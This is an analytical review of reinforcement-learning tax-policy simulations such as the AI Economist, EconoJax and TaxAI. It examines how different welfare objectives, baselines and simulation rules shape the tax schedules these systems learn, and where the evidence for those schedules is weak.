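The researchers needed an elasticity to apply Saez's formula. A standard regression on trial runs with flat taxes gave about 0.87, but in the four-agent world the formula produced the highest welfare under both objectives when the elasticity was set to about 3. With a = 2, as in the US data, and no weight on the rich, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 would lower the top rate from 36% to 14%.

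The researchers attribute much of the gap to trade. In the four-agent world, only the most skilled builder earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket rises, the builder buys less wood and stone, the prices of both fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less even though their own tax rate hasn't changed. Saez's formula leaves out this loss of income because it assumes that people respond to taxes independently of each other. The researchers used the best-performing elasticity in the formula for each map and objective, which makes the comparison stricter than using the regression estimate would.

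The comparison is weaker in its welfare weights, because the researchers gave Saez's formula inverse-income weights in every comparison, even those scored by equality-times-productivity. The formula works with any weights, and rank-based ones like those of Simula and Trannoy would have come closer to that objective. Part of the 12% and 8.6% gains may therefore come from giving the baseline the wrong objective rather than from learning. The gains are smaller in weighted welfare, where the formula and the government agent have roughly the same objective.

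In the 2020 version, which used a single four-agent map, Zheng and colleagues reported a 16% gain in equality times productivity over Saez's tax formula. Compared with no tax, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower, so their product was about 31% higher. They estimated the elasticity in Saez's formula by regression, so a weaker baseline may be one reason the gain over that formula was larger than in 2022. The two versions also differ in the length of training and in where the skilled agents start.

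The 2020 version also describes how the learned tax helped the poorer agents. The most skilled agent bought more materials from the others under the learned tax than under Saez's formula, when it collected more of its own. These purchases moved coins to the poorer agents before the government redistributed anything.

In 2022, the learned schedule in the four-agent world had its highest marginal rates between 39 and 160 coins of income, and its lowest from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. US rates rise with income and Saez rates mostly fall, but the learned rates follow neither pattern. Agents with little building skill earned 9% more from trade than under the other taxes, and the most skilled agent transferred 46% more to the other agents.

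### What changed with the objective

The two objectives led to similar tax schedules with four agents, but the schedules diverged with ten agents on the Open-Quadrant map. Their rates followed different patterns for incomes between 9 and 160 coins and were lower overall under equality-times-productivity. Zheng and colleagues write that these worlds are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules.

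The formulas suggest some possible reasons. The table uses an example of four agents who own 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 coins, and it leaves labour aside. It shows how much each measure rises when a given agent gains one coin, relative to the rise when the poorest agent gains one.

| Coins owned | Equality times productivity | Weighted welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
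| 1,000 | 0 | 0.002 |

Under equality-times-productivity, the value of an extra coin depends only on its owner's rank. Weighted welfare instead takes into account how much the owner already has, and the coin's value falls steeply as that amount rises because richer agents gain less utility from a coin, their utility has less weight, and the extra coin reduces that weight further. If the richest agent owned 1,500 coins, giving it another would slightly lower weighted welfare, because the agent with the highest utility would then count for less in the average. Weighted welfare can therefore reward levelling down too, although this is less likely because labour lowers the utility of agents who work a lot.

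In the four-agent world, one objective gives the richest agent no weight and the other gives it almost none. That agent is also the only one that reaches the upper tax brackets. Both governments therefore have similar reasons to tax it as heavily as they can without discouraging its purchases, which may be why the tax schedules look alike.

With ten agents, the middle group is larger, and the two objectives value its coins differently. Under equality-times-productivity, a coin for the sixth-poorest agent is worth 44% of a coin for the poorest, however many coins each has. Under weighted welfare, it is worth less than 7% if the sixth-poorest agent has four times as many coins as the poorest. A government that maximises equality-times-productivity therefore loses more by taxing the middle, which fits the lower rates.

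The number of agents also matters in itself, because the equality score is corrected for population size. In the earlier flat-tax example with an elasticity of 0.25, this correction lowers the best tax under equality-times-productivity from 50% with four households to 40% with ten. Weighted welfare has no such correction because its weights always add up to 1, and its best tax in that example is the same for any number of households. A larger population would therefore increase the difference between the two schedules in the direction that Zheng and colleagues observed. Researchers could test this by training a government on Sen's index, which has no correction for size, in the same two worlds.

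Both explanations are arithmetic on the formulas and leave out trade and the order of events. Equal sharing of revenue is a less likely cause because, although it softens tax rates less with ten agents than with four, this difference occurs under both objectives.

The choice of objective also changed the ranking of the taxes that were not learned. Saez's formula always beat the US schedule on weighted welfare, but the US schedule often did better on equality-times-productivity, especially with ten agents. This may again be partly because the Saez baseline uses inverse-income weights, which favour it on weighted welfare but not on equality-times-productivity.

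With equality times productivity as the objective, the tax schedule in Split-World also depended on where agents started. When the two most skilled agents started in the half with both materials, the government agent taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When they started in the poorer half, it taxed the higher incomes at higher rates than the lower ones.

### Separating the objective from chance and the map

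Two training runs with the same objective and map can end with different taxes. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues compared the final schedules of every pair of runs. The runs covered 12 settings, one for each combination of the six maps and two objectives, with ten seeds per setting on the Open-Quadrant maps and five on the Split-World maps. The distance between two schedules is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their rates.

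The median distance was 0.15 between runs in the same setting and 0.57 between runs in different settings. Spread evenly over seven brackets, these distances would be gaps of about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket. The setting therefore influenced the tax much more than chance did.

However, a setting consists of a map and an objective. The 80 runs form 2,900 pairs from different settings, but only 300 of these pairs share a map and differ in the objective, so the median of 0.57 could be just as large if the objective made no difference.

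The paper also reports that a randomly chosen different-setting pair is farther apart than a randomly chosen same-setting pair 98% of the time. The 300 pairs that differ only in the objective are about a tenth of all different-setting pairs. Even if the other nine tenths were always farther apart than same-setting pairs, these 300 would have to be farther apart about 80% of the time for the total to reach 98%. If the objective had no effect, they would be farther apart only about half the time.

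The objective therefore changed the tax more than chance would, although this calculation can't show by how many percentage points. Zheng and colleagues have published the raw data, including the final models from every run, so other researchers could calculate the median for the 300 pairs directly.

The paper also reports a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁰ for the difference between same-setting and different-setting pairs. This overstates the evidence because the test treats the pairs as independent, even though each run appears in 79 of them.

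### Tax gaming

Some household agents learned to lower their taxes by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming. It differs from tax evasion because agents in this world can't hide income.

An agent can game the tax by concentrating its income in fewer years when marginal rates fall as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 160 coins of a year's income and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 160 coins every year pays 128 coins over two years. If it earns nothing in the first year and 320 coins in the second, it pays 64 + 16 = 80. If the two rates are swapped, the steady earner pays 32 coins and the uneven earner pays 80.

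High earners gamed both the learned taxes and those from Saez's formula, all of which have rates that fall at some incomes. The researchers saw no gaming under the US schedule, where rates only rise. Across all the taxes, gaming tended to increase with tax revenue. The government agent's taxes lost the most revenue to gaming but still collected the most.

A schedule with steadily rising rates would remove the incentive for gaming, but the government agent didn't choose one. Neither objective requires people with the same total income to pay the same tax. Gaming affects the government agent's reward only if it changes how many coins households own or, under weighted welfare, how much they work.

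### The test with human participants

For the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax with human participants, whom they recruited in the US through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Groups of four played five-minute episodes under no tax, the US schedule, Saez's formula and the learned tax, in random order. Each participant received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game.

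The researchers had to change the simulated world for human participants. They removed trade, because none of the trading interfaces they tried was usable enough, and made building the only action that required labour. People also produced less than the trained agents, so the researchers divided the tax bracket limits by three. They used a fixed tax schedule that the government agent had learned in the simulation, and named it "Camelback" after its shape. Before the rescaling, its high rates applied to incomes between 39 and 160 coins.

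In 51 episodes with 58 participants, this schedule did about as well on equality-times-productivity as Saez's formula and the US schedule, and significantly better than no tax. In a second batch of 60 episodes, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on weighted welfare.

So the tax that the government agent learned under equality-times-productivity had its clearest success on the other objective. This could mean that a tax learned for one objective also serves the other, as the similar schedules in the four-agent simulations suggest. But the paper reports each measure for only one batch, so differences between the batches may explain part of the gap between the two results.

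The test shows that a learned tax can work on people, even though they behave differently from trained agents. Some participants blocked others' access to materials or trapped them in corners, which the trained agents didn't do. The test is weaker evidence of why the tax beat Saez's formula in the simulation, because the researchers had removed the trading through which a tax on the richest agent lowers the income of the poorest. They also didn't test a tax learned with weighted welfare as the objective, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a change of objective.

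### Output alone and equality alone

In 2022, Zheng and colleagues found that households always produced the most, and were always the least equal, when there was no tax. They did not train a government agent to maximise only output or only equality, but this result suggests that a government that valued only output would have had no reason to choose any of the taxes they tested.

At the opposite extreme, Zheng and colleagues tried complete redistribution in 2020. It led to almost perfect equality, but productivity was so low that they left it out of their main comparison. A government that valued only equality would have accepted that result.

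Multiplying equality by productivity gives a low score to policies that sacrifice one for the other, and the product has remained a common measure for this simulated world. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) evaluates tax policies by equality, productivity and their product, which it uses as the measure of overall social welfare. One method in that comparison scored lower because its attempt to raise equality cut productivity sharply. A measure that gave more weight to equality might have ranked the methods differently.

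### How far the results reach

Rawat calls the AI Economist's advantage over Saez's formula "suggestive rather than decisive". The ranking of taxes depends on the welfare function, and households can respond only in ways the program allows. In Gather-Trade-Build, they can work less, trade less or shift income between years, but they can't hide income, leave the country or train for a higher skill. Allowing any of the last three would probably make high tax rates less attractive under both objectives.

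Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to the real world, noting that their simulation has few agents and is not grounded in real data. They also see a trade-off between welfare and simplicity, because the learned tax schedules mix rising and falling rates and are harder to explain than the alternatives.

They also warn that someone could manipulate a future, larger version to increase inequality, then present the result as an AI system's finding. They therefore want any policy that relies on such a simulation to come with code that others can inspect. The objective would be fairly easy to inspect, since each of their two formulas fits on one line. Outsiders would find it harder to judge the map, the skills and the labour costs, which also affect the tax the government agent learns.

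## Other goals and institutions tried in the same simulated world

Since Zheng and colleagues released their code, other researchers have rebuilt or extended the Gather-Trade-Build world. Some gave the government a new tool or changed who decides how it spends tax money. Others replaced the map or the learning method. Isolating the effect of the objective would require training two governments that differ only in their reward, and repeating this with several random seeds. None of these studies reports that full comparison, though some contain part of it.

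### A hundred households without a map

*EconoJax* (Ponse, Plaat and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the simulated world to run faster. Households still gather materials, trade them and turn them into coins, but they no longer move around a map. Training a hundred households and a government takes about 13 minutes on one graphics processor. With the original code, on slower hardware, it took a week to train four households for 150 million of the planned billion steps.

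The government's reward is the change in the product of equality and productivity, where equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. This definition of equality omits the correction for population size, which hardly matters with a hundred households, so the objective is Sen's index times the number of households.

Ponse and colleagues trained the system 15 times, using five seeds for each of three similar sets of skills, and compared the results with a free market with no government. Taxes raised equality, slightly lowered productivity, and increased the product of the two. Average household utility was about the same in both economies, but the median household had clearly higher utility with taxes.

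The government set rates for three brackets modelled on the 2025 Dutch tax brackets. On average, its rates rose with income, whereas the AI Economist's learned schedules mixed rising and falling rates. The objective can't explain this difference by itself, because the brackets, skills, population and training procedure also changed. In some runs with the same reward, the rates fell with income or formed an M shape, so a single learned schedule is weak evidence about the objective behind it.

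### A weight that nobody has varied

EconoJax has a setting ω, between 0 and 1, that controls how much equality counts. Ponse and colleagues print the equality term as ω(1 − Gini) + 1 + ω, but the last plus sign is almost certainly a misprint for a minus. Only a minus gives the 1 − Gini that they plot for the default value, ω = 1. With that correction, the government maximises

(1 − ω × Gini) × total coins

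The government values only output when the equality weight ω is 0, and it maximises Sen's index when ω is 1. In a large population, giving one more coin to a household at rank p, from 0 (poorest) to 1 (richest), adds 1 + ω(1 − 2p) to the government's objective. At ω = 0.5, a coin adds 1.5 if it goes to the poorest household and 0.5 if it goes to the richest. Equality never gets more weight than it does in Sen's index, so no value of ω makes the government care only about inequality.

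The earlier flat-tax example suggests that the tax would not rise evenly with ω. With an elasticity of 0.25, the best tax is zero until ω reaches about 0.67, then rises to 17% at 0.8 and 33% at 1. A designer who set ω to 0.5 as a compromise between output and equality would get a tax of zero, the same as one who ignored equality.

Ponse and colleagues trained governments only at ω = 1. Repeating their 15 runs for eleven values of ω would take about 36 hours on one processor, but no published study seems to do this, in EconoJax or in the original world. The data that Zheng and colleagues released cover only their two objectives. A copy of their code, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *Foundation*, has a guide that lists no weight between equality and productivity. According to the guide, files called scenarios compute the rewards, so any such setting would be in those files.

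### Basic income as a new tool

In *Simulating the Effect of Universal Basic Income on Social Welfare*, Sielmann kept equality times productivity as the objective and let the government pay a universal basic income, an equal and unconditional payment to every household. The government sets the amount each tax period, up to three coins. Households also pay a licence fee at the start of each period, which represents unavoidable costs such as food and rent.

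Episodes last 100 steps, compared with 1,000 in the original simulation. The paper's table of settings lists three household agents, but its text describes six. In early training some agents learned to do nothing, so Sielmann made each house take 20% less labour to build than the one before.

The new basic income overlaps with the equal sharing of tax revenue that the government already used. Taxes pay for the basic income, and the government shares any remaining revenue equally. If it collects 4 coins per household and sets a basic income of 3, each household receives those 3 coins plus 1 coin of remaining revenue, the same 4 coins it would receive without a basic income. The basic income changes a household's payment only when it exceeds the revenue per household, and the government then has to borrow.

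Borrowing can raise the government's score, equality multiplied by productivity, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose two households have 20 and 80 coins. Equality is 0.4 and productivity is 100, so the score is 40. If the government borrows 20 coins and gives each household 10, they have 30 and 90, and equality rises to 0.5. Productivity stays at 100 because Sielmann's formula subtracts the government's debt, so the score rises to 50. The debt carries no interest, and the government repays it only when it has a surplus.

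Sielmann tested each combination of rules in 15 copies of the simulation. With the licence fee fixed at two coins, both equality and productivity were higher when the government chose the basic income than when there was none. Borrowing might account for some of the gain in equality, but not for the gain in productivity.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the household agents had trained with a basic income, which Sielmann then switched off without retraining them. They may have done worse because the conditions were unfamiliar. Sielmann gives this as a reason not to trust a comparison with the original rules, but it applies equally to the comparison with a fixed fee. A fairer test would train separate populations with and without a basic income. Even that test would only show the effect of a basic income under one objective, so it would not show the effect of changing the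 objective.

The learned tax rates were close to those from Saez's formula, though somewhat lower on small incomes. The two taxes scored about the same on the product, but the learned one led to more equality.

### Who decides how to spend the taxes

In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, Dizaji (2024) varied the form of government. Six households, three experts and three novices, can build houses, trade them or trade building skill. Tax money goes toward increasing the supply of wood, stone or iron. The government agent sets the tax rates in every version, but who chooses the materials differs between versions.

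| Form of government | Who chooses the materials |
|---|---|
| Full-Libertarian | Each household, for its own taxes |
| Semi-Libertarian, Inclusive | All households, by vote |
| Semi-Libertarian, Arbitrary | A random half of the households, by vote |
| Semi-Libertarian, Extractive | The richest half of the households, by vote |
| Full-Utilitarian | The government agent |

"Utilitarian" here means that the government decides centrally. It does not mean that the government maximises the sum of utilities.

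Dizaji ran the simulation twice for each of five forms of government, once with equality times productivity as the government's reward and once with weighted welfare. Only the reward differs between the two runs, so comparing them is the right way to measure its effect. But Dizaji averages them to compensate for having only one run per setting, which hides any effect of the reward.

The separate results could still be informative. If the objective made no difference, the chance that the same objective would produce the more equal economy in all five pairs would be 1 in 16. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) has six more pairs with the same two rewards, and the chance of agreement across all eleven would be about 1 in 1,000. The code for both studies is public, so other researchers could rerun them and report the results for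 each objective separately.

The averages offer some evidence, though weak, of how the forms of government compare. Productivity, equality and the position of the worst-off household were all highest under the Full-Utilitarian form. Among the three voting systems, productivity was highest when all votes counted, but equality and the position of the worst-off household were highest when a random half voted.

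An earlier study that Dizaji summarises used the same forms of government in a world without trade in houses or skill. In that study, productivity was highest under the Full-Libertarian form, and the Inclusive vote led to the most equality and the most output among the voting systems. Both rankings changed between the two studies. The new kinds of trade may be the reason, but with so few runs, the changes could also be due to chance.

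In the communication and teaching study, six households earn more by building together, but they must first agree on names for the materials. Dizaji again averages over the two objectives. Households agreed faster under the Full-Utilitarian form. In the version with teachers and students, greater agreement went with more equality, which a government that looked only at equality would count as progress, but also with lower productivity and a worse position for the poorest household.

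Dizaji's house-building study also includes a version in which language models play the households and the government, which is instructed to care about either equality or productivity. Households seemed to build slightly more houses with the Full-Utilitarian form of government under the equality goal, and more with the Full-Libertarian form under the productivity goal. The best form may thus depend on the goal, but each combination of form and goal had only one run. The result also concerns how a language model follows an instruction, because this government does not learn from a reward.

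### A ruler who favours the rich

An earlier study by Dizaji, *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Emergence of Social Classes*, modelled a ruler who returns tax money arbitrarily and mostly to richer households. A household qualifies for a payment if its income in the last tax period exceeded a threshold drawn at random between 70% and 80% of the average. The program splits the revenue equally among the households that qualify, then raises or lowers their shares at random.

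Suppose the government collects 100 coins and two of the five households qualify. An equal share would be 50 coins, but each household receives a random amount from 20 to 80, so the payments may not add up to the revenue. If all five qualify, there is no random part and each receives 20 coins.

Dizaji tested this ruler on two maps. One spreads the materials evenly, while the other puts each material in its own vertical band. Each map had four runs, each with a different government reward. Household incomes and tax revenue fell to zero in three of the four runs on the banded map, but in none on the even map. Productivity was higher and the worst-off household was better off on the even map. Equality was higher on the banded map, where the households were equally poor.

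The difference between the maps is the study's main result. Dizaji relates it to a theory by the historian Homa Katouzian, who traces arbitrary rule in Iran to its dry climate and isolated villages. But every run had an arbitrary ruler, so the study can't show whether the ruler caused the collapse. Each house needs two different materials, and separate bands make it harder to collect both, so production might have collapsed under equal sharing too.

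The objective may also have mattered, since one of the four governments on the banded map avoided collapse. But each reward was run only once, so the difference could equally be due to chance.

The study also illustrates how the same objective can encourage different taxes under different rules. A government that values equality has a reason to tax when it shares the revenue equally, but a reason to tax less when the revenue goes to richer households, because taxes then tend to widen the gap between them and the rest. Dizaji notes that the government's reward treats all households alike, so the favouritism comes entirely from the payment rule. An observer who saw only the low taxes might wrongly conclude that the government did not value equality.

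### One goal and three ways to learn

*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* keeps the original four-household world and gives the government the goal of balancing productivity with equality. The experiment compares three learning methods for the government and varies nothing else. The simplest is proximal policy optimisation, which Zheng and colleagues also used. A second method, MBPO, also learns to predict how the economy will develop and trains partly on those predictions.

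The paper's new method, SWM-AP, adds estimates of the households' hidden traits, such as skill. One network uses complete episodes to infer the traits that best explain what each household did. A second network learns to make the same estimates while an episode is still in progress. The government uses these estimates to predict how households will respond to a tax, and trains on simulated episodes as well as real ones.

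This government could not tax skill directly even if it estimated every household's skill perfectly, because households with the same income face the same tax. Knowing their skills would only help it choose a better tax schedule to apply to all households.

SWM-AP achieved about the same productivity as proximal policy optimisation with considerably more equality, while MBPO cut productivity sharply. The learning method can therefore change the balance between productivity and equality even when the goal and the simulated world stay the same. If two studies use different algorithms and different objectives, either could explain a difference in equality between their governments.

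### The same product with different incomes

This experiment reports equality and productivity separately, which shows differences that are lost when the two are multiplied together. But the separate figures do not always show how the poor are doing. The table shows three invented outcomes for four households. Weighted welfare is calculated with the AI Economist's formula, omitting labour.

| Outcome | Incomes | Total income | Equality score | Product | Weighted welfare |
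|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 45, 60, 85 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 13.8 |
| B | 30, 30, 30, 110 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 19.1 |
| C | 25, 35, 35, 55 | 150 | 0.8 | 120 | 18.5 |

All three outcomes have the same product of equality and productivity. The separate figures show that C is a smaller and more equal economy, but they are identical for A and B, although the poorest household has three times as much in B as in A.

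The product is the same for A and B because the income changes cancel out when multiplied by the rank-based welfare weights. Moving from A to B gives the poorest household 20 more coins at a weight of 2, which adds 40 to the product. The second household loses 15 at a weight of 1.33 and the third loses 30 at 0.67, and each loss subtracts 20. The richest household gains 25, which doesn't change the product. Sen's index is also the same for A and B, because their total incomes and Gini coefficients are equal.

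Weighted welfare ranks B first and A last, as would a government that prioritised the worst-off household. Researchers can detect the difference if they report the lowest income alongside equality and productivity, much as Dizaji reports the position of the worst-off household. A government that maximises the product of equality and productivity has no reason to prefer B to A, so the learning algorithm, the seed or the rules of the simulation may determine how much the poorest household gets.

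## TaxAI and its four government rewards, 2023

Mi and colleagues released the TaxAI simulator in 2023 and presented it the next year at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Households in TaxAI can invest, while those in the Gather-Trade-Build world can keep coins but can't invest them. Researchers can also choose among four rewards for the government without changing the rest of the program.

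### An economy built on saving

TaxAI follows the Bewley-Aiyagari model, a standard model of wealth inequality in economics. Households in this model can't borrow or insure themselves against a loss of income, so they save in good years to consume in bad ones.

Luck affects a household through its productivity e, which changes every year:

log e_t = 0.982 × log e_(t−1) + 0.2 × u_t

where u is a random draw that averages zero. A typical draw changes productivity by about 20%, and half of the effect on log e remains after 38 years, so one bad year can depress a household's wages for decades. A household also has a chance of about two in a million each year of becoming a "super-star", with 504 times the average productivity. In an economy of 100 households, this would happen in roughly one 300-year run in 15. If the super-star worked the same hours as everyone else, it would supply about 84%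 of all labour, measured by productivity.

A household's utility depends on its consumption c and its working hours h:

u = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ) − h^(1+η)/(1+η)

Mi and colleagues set θ to 1 and η to 2. At θ = 1 the first term would divide by zero, so economists by convention replace it with a logarithm, which gives u = log c − h³/3.

The firm produces Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour, measured by multiplying each person's hours by their productivity and adding up the results. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26%, and doubling labour alone raises it by 59%. Capital loses 6% of its value each year. Since household savings fund both capital and government debt, capital equals savings minus debt. A government that taxes more than it spends can therefore pay off debt and leave more savings for the firm.

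The AI Economist pays tax revenue back to households in equal shares, but TaxAI uses it to cover government spending and debt, and households gain no utility from the spending. A tax on the rich therefore helps the poor only indirectly in TaxAI, for example if the government pays off debt and the additional capital raises wages. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends TaxAI and gives each household an equal share of government spending.

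### A tax with two parameters

A household with income i pays

T(i) = i − (1 − τ) × i^(1−ξ) / (1 − ξ)

and its marginal rate is 1 − (1 − τ) × i^(−ξ). The parameter τ sets the general level of the tax, and ξ sets how steeply the marginal rate rises with income. If ξ is 0, everyone pays a flat rate of τ. The table shows the rates for a τ of 0.2.

| Income | Marginal rate, ξ = 0 | Marginal rate, ξ = 0.05 | Average rate, ξ = 0.05 |
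|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| 100 | 20% | 36.5% | 33.1% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 43.4% | 40.4% |

The rates depend on the unit of money. With these parameters, a household that earns $100,000 faces a marginal rate of 36.5% if the program measures income in thousands of dollars, but 55% if it uses single dollars. Readers therefore need to know the unit, as well as the learned τ and ξ, to tell how heavy the tax is.

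The formula also limits the shape of the tax schedule. Marginal rates can rise with income, stay flat or fall, but they can't rise and then fall. TaxAI's government therefore can't learn a schedule like the AI Economist's Camelback, whatever its objective.

A higher τ reduces every after-tax income by the same percentage, so it has no direct effect on the income Gini coefficient. A higher ξ narrows the gaps between after-tax incomes. If a household has no savings and consumes its whole after-tax wage, its utility is highest when its working hours h satisfy h³ = 1 − ξ. A higher τ lowers the reward for an hour's work but increases the household's need for money, and under this utility function the two effects cancel exactly, leaving hours unchanged. Raising ξ from 0 to 0.2 cuts hours by 7%. In this simple case, only ξ creates a conflict between equality and output.

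The wealth tax uses the same formula with its own two parameters. In an example by Mi and colleagues, where τ is 0.5 and ξ is 0.05, the tax on savings of 1,040 is 653 in a single year. The government also sets its spending as a share of output, so it makes five choices a year. The consumption tax stays at 6.5%.

Before choosing a policy, the government agent observes the wage, along with the average wealth, income and productivity of the richest 10% and the poorest 50% of households. It gets no direct information about the 40% in between, although they also affect the two Gini coefficients in its reward.

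### Which data the economy starts from

Mi and colleagues take households' starting wealth from the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the US Federal Reserve asks families what they own and owe. They also use the survey's wealth-to-income ratio, 6.6, to set the maximum working hours.

However, the first version of the paper by Mi and colleagues names the 2013 survey. The wealth-to-income ratio is the same in both versions, and the results match after rounding. Perhaps one version names the wrong year, or the researchers updated the description without repeating the experiments. Either way, the results are weak evidence about the US economy in 2022. This matters less for comparing rewards, because every government starts from the same data.

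### Training the government and the households in turn

Mi and colleagues test several learning algorithms, including their own, the bi-level mean-field actor-critic. Training begins without income or wealth taxes and with government spending at 18.9% of output. Each agent has an actor, a network that chooses actions, and a critic, a network that estimates the return they will bring. The bi-level algorithm trains the households while the government's policy is fixed, then trains the government while the households' policy is fixed, and repeats this until both policies settle. It is called "mean-field" because a household's critic uses the average action of the other households instead of each one's action separately, a shortcut for large populations. All households share one actor, which takes the government's current choices as an input, so they can react to a new tax without retraining.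 *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further and measured how much an agent could still gain by changing its own policy; if no agent can gain anything, the government and households are in equilibrium.

### The four formulas

| Reward | Value in each year |
|---|---|
| Growth | (Y_t − Y_(t−1)) / Y_(t−1) |
| Inequality | −Gini(income) × Gini(wealth) |
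| Welfare | sum of u over all households |
| Mixed | (Y_t − Y_(t−1)) / Y_t − ω₁ × Gini(income) × Gini(wealth) + ω₂ × sum of u |

Both Gini coefficients use amounts after tax. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ set how much inequality and welfare count in the mixed reward.

### What the growth reward asks for

When output changes by a few percent, the growth rate is close to the change in the logarithm of output. The discounted sum can then be rearranged as in the AI Economist. If the run lasts until year T and γ is the discount factor, the return is approximately

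(1 − γ) × (log Y₀ + γ log Y₁ + … + γ^(T−1) log Y_(T−1)) + γ^T log Y_T − log(starting output)

The weights on the logarithms add up to 1, so the government in effect maximises a weighted average of log output over the run. With TaxAI's discount factor of 0.975, the first 27 years account for about half the weight. The government gains most by raising output early and keeping it high, and its reward is the same whether the extra output goes to the richest household or the poorest.

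The approximation fails for large changes. If output doubles and then halves, the rewards are 1 and −0.5, which sum to 0.5 before discounting, although output is back where it started. The total growth reward is therefore higher in an unstable economy than in a stable one with the same average log output. The mixed reward divides by this year's output instead of last year's, so the same two changes give 0.5 and −1, which sum to −0.5. Mi and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may be a misprint.

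Large changes may be common early in training. In the paper's sample run of the growth task, which uses random actions, the government's reward in one year is 8.4. Under the formula, economic output would have risen more than ninefold that year, unless the code scales the reward differently.

### More output than households want

A government that values only output has no reason to stop raising investment. If labour is constant and the firm invests the same share s of output every year, capital settles at the level where investment just replaces the 6% that wears out each year, and output per unit of labour is √(s/0.06). Households and the government consume the remaining share of output, 1 − s. The table sets output and consumption each to 100 at an investment share of one third.

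| Share of output invested | Output | Left for consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77 | 93 |
| 33% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 122 | 92 |
| 80% | 155 | 46 |

Consumption is highest when the economy invests a third of its output, which equals the exponent on capital. Economists call this the golden rule of saving. If the economy invests more, output still rises, but households consume less in every future year because most of the additional output replaces worn-out capital.

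With TaxAI's parameters, a 4% return on savings is consistent with an investment share of about 20%. This is below the golden rule, so some additional saving would eventually raise consumption, but households have to consume less while the capital builds up. If they have an annual discount factor of 0.975 and face no risk, the best long-run investment share is about 23%, still well below the golden rule.

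The government can encourage households to save by taxing savings lightly, though it can't order them to. It can also collect more than it spends and pay off debt, which forces the population as a whole to save through the tax system.

Longer working hours also raise output. In the simple case without savings or progressive taxes, a household is best off at h = 1. If it works 50% more, it produces and consumes 50% more, which adds 0.41 to its utility, but the extra work subtracts 0.79. The net loss is as bad as losing about a third of its consumption. The growth reward includes the extra output but not this loss. Taxing wealth is one way to lengthen hours, because a household with less to live on has to earn more.

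### What the inequality reward asks for

Because the reward multiplies the wealth and income Gini coefficients, the effect of reducing one depends on the level of the other. In a test without taxes, the wealth Gini was 0.79 and the income Gini 0.39, which gives a reward of −0.79 × 0.39, or about −0.31. That run lasted only one year, so the figures should be close to the starting distribution. At these levels, lowering the income Gini by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.0079, about twice the 0.0039 gained by lowering the wealth Gini by the same amount.

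The imbalance grows if the government reduces income inequality first. Once the income Gini is down to 0.2, lowering it by a point raises the reward four times as much as lowering the wealth Gini by a point. An income Gini of 0.1 with wealth inequality unchanged gives a reward of −0.079, which is better than the −0.09 for lowering both coefficients to 0.3. If incomes were perfectly equal, the reward would reach its maximum of zero no matter how unequal wealth remained. Adding the two coefficients instead of multiplying them would avoid this, because a point off either would always count the same.

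The reward doesn't depend on how much there is to distribute. Halving everyone's income and wealth leaves both coefficients unchanged, and making the rich poorer improves them even if nobody else gains. TaxAI makes that outcome especially likely because it has no equal payments to households. The tax formula can pay money to the poor, but with τ at 0 and ξ at 0.2 it pays only households with incomes below about three units. If the program measures income in dollars, hardly any household would qualify unless τ were negative.

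### What the welfare reward asks for

The welfare reward is strictly utilitarian, but it still favours the poor. Because utility is logarithmic, a small increase in consumption adds ten times as much utility for a household that consumes a tenth as much. The reward also subtracts the effort of working, so a government can't raise it by making people work extra hours when the effort outweighs the benefit to them. It is the only one of the three single-goal rewards that includes both the size of the economy and its distribution.

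The welfare reward ignores wealth except as a source of future consumption. Two households with equal consumption and working hours contribute equally to this year's reward, even if one owns a hundred times as much. *ADAGE* (2025), a general framework for simulations in which a leader sets rules for many followers, uses TaxAI's economy with a government that maximises household welfare.

### The mixed reward depends on unpublished weights

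The mixed reward sums terms of very different sizes. Growth of 3% adds 0.03 and the Gini product subtracts about 0.31, while individual households' rewards range from −25 to 14 in the sample output with random actions.

The terms also differ in how often they count a gain. A permanent 1% rise in output adds to the growth term only once. A lasting improvement in any of the other terms counts every year, which over a full run with discounting adds up to about 40 times its value in a single year. The table compares permanent changes in an economy of 100 households with both weights set to 1.

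| Permanent change from the first year | Added to the government's return |
|---|---|
| Output 1% higher | 0.01 |
| One Gini coefficient 1% lower | 0.12 |
| Every household's consumption 1% higher | 40 |

With equal weights, the mixed reward would be almost the same as the welfare reward. For the three changes in the table to count equally, ω₁ would have to be about 0.08 and ω₂ about 0.00025. These weights would work only for a simulation with 100 households, because welfare is summed over the population while growth and the Gini coefficients are not. With 10,000 households, the same ω₂ would give welfare a hundred times as much influence.

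Neither version of the paper gives the weights that Mi and colleagues used in the mixed reward, so readers can't tell from it which goal that government mainly pursued. The weights may be in the configuration file that their public code loads. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* uses TaxAI's rewards but describes the mixed one as a combination of GDP and inequality, without the welfare term, and gives no weights either. The tax that maximizes a weighted sum can also jump from one extreme to another when a weight changes slightly, as in the flat-tax example.

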